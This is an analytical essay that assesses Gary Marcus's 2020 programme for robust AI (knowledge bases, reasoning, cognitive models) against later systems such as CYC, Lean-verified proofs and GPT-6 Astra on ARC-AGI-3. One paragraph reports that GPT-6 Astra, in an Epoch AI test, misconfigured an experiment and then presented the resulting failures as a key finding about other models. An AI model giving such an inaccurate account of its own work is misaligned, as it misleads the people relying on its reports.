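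The hand-coding was as laborious as Marcus had feared. Cycorp, the company behind CYC, had its staff examine random pieces of text for things the writer took for granted. For example, a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" assumes that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalised each item as far as they could. After four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, CYC had tens of millions of rules and assertions.

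CYC also struggled to reason quickly over its knowledge. A general theorem prover could in principle have done all the reasoning, but more than a million queries in a row that reached it ran out of time, and Lenat's team quietly switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper. CYC relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that CYC can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another recognises quadratic equations. When CYC was too slow in a new application, the team would ask human experts how they solved the problem so quickly, and often built a new reasoner from the answer. This engineering is clever, but it relies on the kind of hand-built insight that Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" warns against, and it gives little hope of a general reasoning tool that works at scale.

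Lenat and Marcus propose several ways to combine CYC with LLMs. CYC could check an LLM's claims, explain them, or generate millions of common-sense statements to train it on. Most usefully for Marcus's second step, an LLM could translate ordinary English into CYC's logic, so CYC's store of knowledge could grow with less manual work. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its translation made the date the thing that touched the object. They thought even a garbled translation might reduce the work CYC had to do.

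Few researchers followed them. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which takes up their list, CYC has had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because it is a closed system.

### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Mathematics best suits explicit knowledge and formal reasoning because its rules have no exceptions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's LLM, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant. Lean is a symbolic program that checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

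According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two other tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. There was no paper for people to read, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

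Other AI work in mathematics that month used Lean as well:

- Anthropic produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as reported by Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. People had first proved the theorem in the 1990s.
- OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists in a Lean version and in a written one of 1,147 pages. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the written one was still unreleased, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.
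- Anthropic posted Lean code, credited to a Claude model, that is meant to prove that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as described by Linford (2026), in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*.

Marcus can take a good deal of encouragement from this. Alpöge's code builds on Mathlib, a large library of formal definitions and theorems that is about as close to a CYC for mathematics as anyone has come. The work is also divided much as Lenat and Marcus had proposed, with an LLM making suggestions and a symbolic system rejecting the false ones. People trust the proof because of Lean's reliability rather than Claude's.

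But a checker does not find a proof. Alpöge guided the search over months, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Some results also did not start out in Lean. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Voss's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (2026) reports that critics found the manuscripts vague, whereas Lean code either compiles or doesn't. The symbolic half of these systems seems to have contributed more to certainty about the results than to the ideas behind them.

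### Open-ended work

There is no equivalent of Lean for deciding which result matters most or whether a chart is too cluttered. The research group Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work by giving them tasks its staff do and holding them to the same standards. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer ones, met the standard for employees.

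In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra mistook the cause, though it probably had the relevant knowledge and would have given the right explanation if asked. It didn't use that knowledge when it was needed. Marcus suspected in 2020 that the real bottleneck might be "having the right information accessible", and a bigger knowledge base would not by itself remove it.

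### Whether LLMs now supply both

LLMs have acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge without anyone writing axioms for them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still finds areas where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 falls well behind people, but writes that these gaps are no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations". GPT-2's rolling water was an error of that kind. LLMs can also cope with novelty. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore and solve unfamiliar environments, and beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. A system that can do this may well have something like Marcus's frameworks for space and causality. If so, it probably learned them from data, which Marcus doubted would work.

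The best argument for Marcus's position is reliability. The most dependable AI reasoning in 2026 relied on an explicit library and a symbolic checker, and where neither was available, the same generation of models fell short of a competent employee. An explicit store also lets people trace and correct errors, which better training does not obviously allow. CYC can list every rule behind an answer and each rule's source, so a person can find the faulty rule and correct it.

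Grading may also explain the contrast between mathematics and office work. A program can grade a proof, which makes mathematics easy to train on as well as easy to check. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. LLMs may therefore struggle with open-ended work for lack of good grading in training rather than for lack of a knowledge base. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same LLM open-ended tasks with and without a store like CYC's. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining LLMs with such stores but reported no such comparison.

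Marcus's claim that machines need an explicit knowledge base now looks wrong for everyday facts. His case for reasoning that people can check is stronger, but the guarantees that the proof assistant Lean provides for mathematics do not extend to common sense, where the rules are only usually true.

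## Cognitive models of a changing situation

Marcus's fourth step concerns knowledge of who and what is involved in a particular situation and how things change. Without this knowledge, a machine could store the fact that broken bottles leak but lose track of which bottle broke.

### What a cognitive model contains

Marcus uses the term "cognitive model" for what a person builds up about a particular state of affairs, such as a friend's news over the course of a conversation or the plot of a novel. At a minimum it contains:

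- entities, such as the characters in a story and the objects they have
- properties, such as an object's colour or a character's goals
- times and events, such as when two characters met and what one of them knew at that point

Marcus's simplest example is a bookshelf. Someone tells you that they put two books on an empty shelf, so you picture a shelf holding two books. When they say they added another, you update the picture to three, even though you never saw the shelf and nobody told you the total.

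A harder example requires inferring events that nobody observed. At 12:00 a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that contains a cookie. At 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is nowhere to be seen. Marcus infers that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. The child must have taken the cookie out before eating it and before closing the jar. But the evidence doesn't show whether the child ate the cookie before or after closing the jar, so a good model leaves that order open.

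Some of these inferences are more secure than others. A cookie cannot leave a closed jar, so someone must have opened the jar, and only the child was there. The child probably ate the cookie, but this is a guess based on what children do with cookies, since the child might have put it in a pocket. A system would need to track this difference so that it could revise the guess if the cookie turned up later.

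AI programs had models like this long before 2020. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) recorded the positions of a set of blocks and reasoned over that record. CYC's hand-written record of *Romeo and Juliet* was much richer. Building such records automatically is difficult partly because a description often fits more than one situation.

### The failures Marcus blamed on missing models

Marcus wrote in a prompt to GPT-2 that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaners the day before and had not picked them up, and asked where they were. GPT-2 generated "at my mom's house." In another prompt, he wrote that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but were incorrect.

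While Marcus was editing the paper, Google released Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. When asked for its favourite band, Meena named Avenged Sevenfold. It then named the same band as its least favourite, but switched back when the user questioned this. In another conversation, it described itself first as learning Cantonese and then as a native speaker.

His other main example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. DeepMind's program DQN played it at a superhuman level, though nothing in its design explicitly represented the paddle, the ball or the bricks. In 2017 Kansky and colleagues tested programs that learn in this way on slightly altered versions of the game. Moving the paddle up a few pixels made the programs' performance collapse, whereas a person would quickly adjust.

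Marcus's examples do not establish his conclusion that GPT-2 has "no representation of the properties of individual entities as they evolve over time." From the clothes example, we can reasonably conclude that no accurate record of the clothes determined GPT-2's answer on that occasion. But GPT-2 might have had such a record and failed to use it, or used it on most other occasions. The frog example is weaker evidence, because a system could track every arrival and departure and then get the sum wrong. Meena has no real taste in music to keep track of, so its contradictions show only that its earlier answers did not constrain its later ones.

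The Breakout result is the most informative, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. It suggests that the program had tied its play to the usual layout and did not treat the paddle as an object that could be somewhere else. Even so, the program might have had a partial model that worked only for that layout. Marcus grants in a footnote that the internal states of such systems may correlate with parts of a model, but he argues that the systems' poor transfer to new circumstances undermines any strong claim of this sort. He therefore accepts transfer as a test of whether a system has a model.

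A program's success at a game can also be misleading. Marcus mentions that a program can do well at some Atari games, such as Pong, without looking at the screen, because these games always start and unfold in the same way.

### Two conjectures and a miracle

Marcus conjectures that the fourth step depends on the other three. His example is a car-like shape in the water, which deserves a second look in a gangster film because people in such films push cars into rivers. He also conjectures that robust AI is impossible without the ability to build and represent rich cognitive models. If both are right, all four steps are necessary.

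Marcus contrasts the machines with his children, who read the sentence "The cat is on the mat" over his shoulder. He asked his seven-year-old whether an elephant could go on the mat, and the child answered that it depended on the size of the mat. The child had imagined a scene, noticed that the sentence left something out and reasoned about it, without any training examples. Marcus writes that expecting models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger training corpora is "like waiting for a miracle."

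### The old prompts on newer systems

Marcus could soon try the same prompts on GPT-3, a much larger LLM. Marcus and Davis (2020) published 157 tests of it in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, to accompany *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their critical article in MIT Technology Review. Two years later, they tried 80 of the prompts on an improved version in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022).

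| Prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3, August 2020 | GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the clothes? | "at my mom's house" | "I have a lot of clothes" | at the dry cleaners |
| How many frogs are there now? | seventeen | seven | 5 |

Overall, GPT-3 succeeded on 45% of the tests in 2020 and 50% in 2022. Marcus and Davis call the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a related system answered sensibly. They took the frogs as a sign that a new version can lose an ability an older one had. That may be right in general, but the "5" in 2022 could have been bad luck, because the 2022 setting allowed some randomness, while the 2020 setting always picked the most likely words.

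Failures in these tests can also depend heavily on the prompt. When GPT-3 was told that 38 of 60 potential jurors had been released, it wrote that this left a jury of twelve. The prompt had ended with an extra space, and without it GPT-3 gave the correct number, 22. A 2020 LessWrong post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, retried Marcus's GPT-2 failures on GPT-3 as questions to a fictional Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled them all well. A system whose success depends on the prompt's wording has some of the ability being tested, but it isn't robust.

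### What language models keep track of

Later researchers have tested this ability, which they call entity tracking, on many more stories and compared LLMs with people. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that it appears in LLMs with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Both people and LLMs were less accurate in more complicated situations, but LLM accuracy rose with model size until it exceeded human accuracy. The LLMs had the ability before any training to follow instructions, so it came from predicting text. Earlier studies had found reliable tracking only in large models trained on a great deal of computer code, and the new study suggests that the artificial tasks in those studies may be part of the reason.

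Marcus also wants a cognitive model to include what each character knows. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses stories in which one character moves an object. In 192 passages, the last sentence concerns the character who moved it, so an LLM that has tracked the object's location should rate the new location as more likely than the old one. In the harder version, a character has a false belief about where the object is, and the LLM has to rate the locations according to that belief. In the Olmo2 family of LLMs, larger models were more accurate on the false-belief version.

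So some tracking does emerge from text, but it may work differently from what Marcus had in mind. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined the internal activity of LLMs as they read about a series of changes. The LLMs gathered the relevant facts once it was clear what the question would be, rather than updating a full picture of the situation after each change. Both methods give the same answer as long as the LLM can still see every earlier change. Long tasks are riskier because early events may drop out of the text that the LLM can see.

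Researchers also disagree about how deep these models go. The best-known evidence for them is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found signs of the board's state in its internal activity, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites it as evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a model of the world behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) used a stricter test, adapting networks to a range of new tasks and examining what they relied on when they generalised. The Othello network relied on rules of thumb rather than the state of the board, and another network, trained on orbits, did not recover the law of gravity. Both networks fail Marcus's test of transfer.

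Training a network directly on how situations change seems to help. *From Word to World* (2025) had LLMs predict the next state of a text-based environment after each action. With enough varied training, they tracked the state coherently over many steps, and agents that used their predictions made safer decisions. The benefit shrank when the training had not covered the relevant behaviour or when the environment was complex. These models did better than GPT-2, but they still depended on their training data in the way Marcus criticised.

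### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes close to a direct test of the fourth step. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that each game presents a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and some legal actions, without stating the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

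The first results fit Marcus's argument. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, studied 160 replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to use that to work out how the whole game worked. In one game, Opus had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, but that misunderstanding left it stuck on the second level.

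GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Those notes were compact and looked like code. One read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Others listed planned changes in order, such as extending one mechanism before shortening another.

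The notes match much of Marcus's 2020 description:

| Part of a cognitive model | In Astra's notes |
|---|---|
| Entities | the player, a hub, coloured mechanisms |
| Properties | position, orientation, length, whether the player is carrying anything |
| Times and events | turn numbers, ordered plans |
| What characters know and want | not in ARC Prize's examples |

They are explicit, and Astra wrote them without help and used them to plan. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it also built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened.

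Astra's score of 99.9% is harder to interpret. It came from a non-standard harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize cannot see that reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it contains anything like the notes. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning Astra did. With the non-standard harness, it never fell below 96.7%. Good memory evidently matters a great deal, whatever its form. By December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, again only with the non-standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

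Work on the previous LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a better idea of what explicit models add. It scored 13.33% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues then put it in a harness that made it write each game's workings as a program, test the program against everything it had seen and use it to plan. The score rose to 95.35%, with no change to the LLM. This is some of the best evidence for Marcus's fourth step, though the harness changed several things at once and kept the better of two runs for games that first scored below 80. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that memory alone also helped, tripling the same LLM's score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

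Marcus, who has long campaigned for symbolic world models, responded to Astra on the day ARC Prize published its analysis. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates such models. He said nobody knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question", and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

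Marcus can claim some vindication, since he argued for explicit, updatable models when few researchers were working on them. But he also said it was hopeless to wait for them to emerge from bigger training sets, and Astra's notes did emerge from some kind of training. OpenAI has disclosed too little about that training to show whether more text, practice at solving problems or something else was responsible. His caution about robustness is reasonable, since ARC Prize itself points out that the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike most of life.

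### Marcus's grades for the four steps

On 27 May 2026, three months before Astra, Marcus assessed progress on his four steps in a post on X. He wrote that the field had gone a long way towards the first, citing Claude Code and a DeepMind system that had solved nine open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. He saw little progress on the other three. In his view, LLMs were only a partial and unreliable substitute for explicit stores of knowledge, and the field still lacked reliable reasoning from incomplete information and explicit world models that a system could build and reason over. He blamed the delay on an excessive commitment to scaling.

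Marcus also wrote that if the field had done everything he suggested in 2020, "we might actually have reached AGI by now." This claim, though hedged, is stronger than the paper's, which did not promise that the four steps would produce even robust AI. Nobody can test it, because nobody followed the whole programme.

Astra ought to raise Marcus's grade for the fourth step. Marcus asks for explicit world models that a system can induce and reason over, and Astra produces them for games it has never seen. So far, the improvement is limited to small worlds where everything that matters is on the screen or can be discovered by pressing a button. A novel or a workplace also contains people with plans and mistaken beliefs, and nobody has shown Astra accurately tracking these over a long period.

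A higher grade would create a problem for another part of his argument. He conjectured that machines could not build rich cognitive models without large stores of knowledge and good reasoning, and in May he judged that the field had made little progress on either. If Astra builds such models anyway, then either those two steps are more advanced than he thought, perhaps inside the LLM, or the fourth step does not depend on them. He could still reply that a model of a puzzle game is not a rich one.
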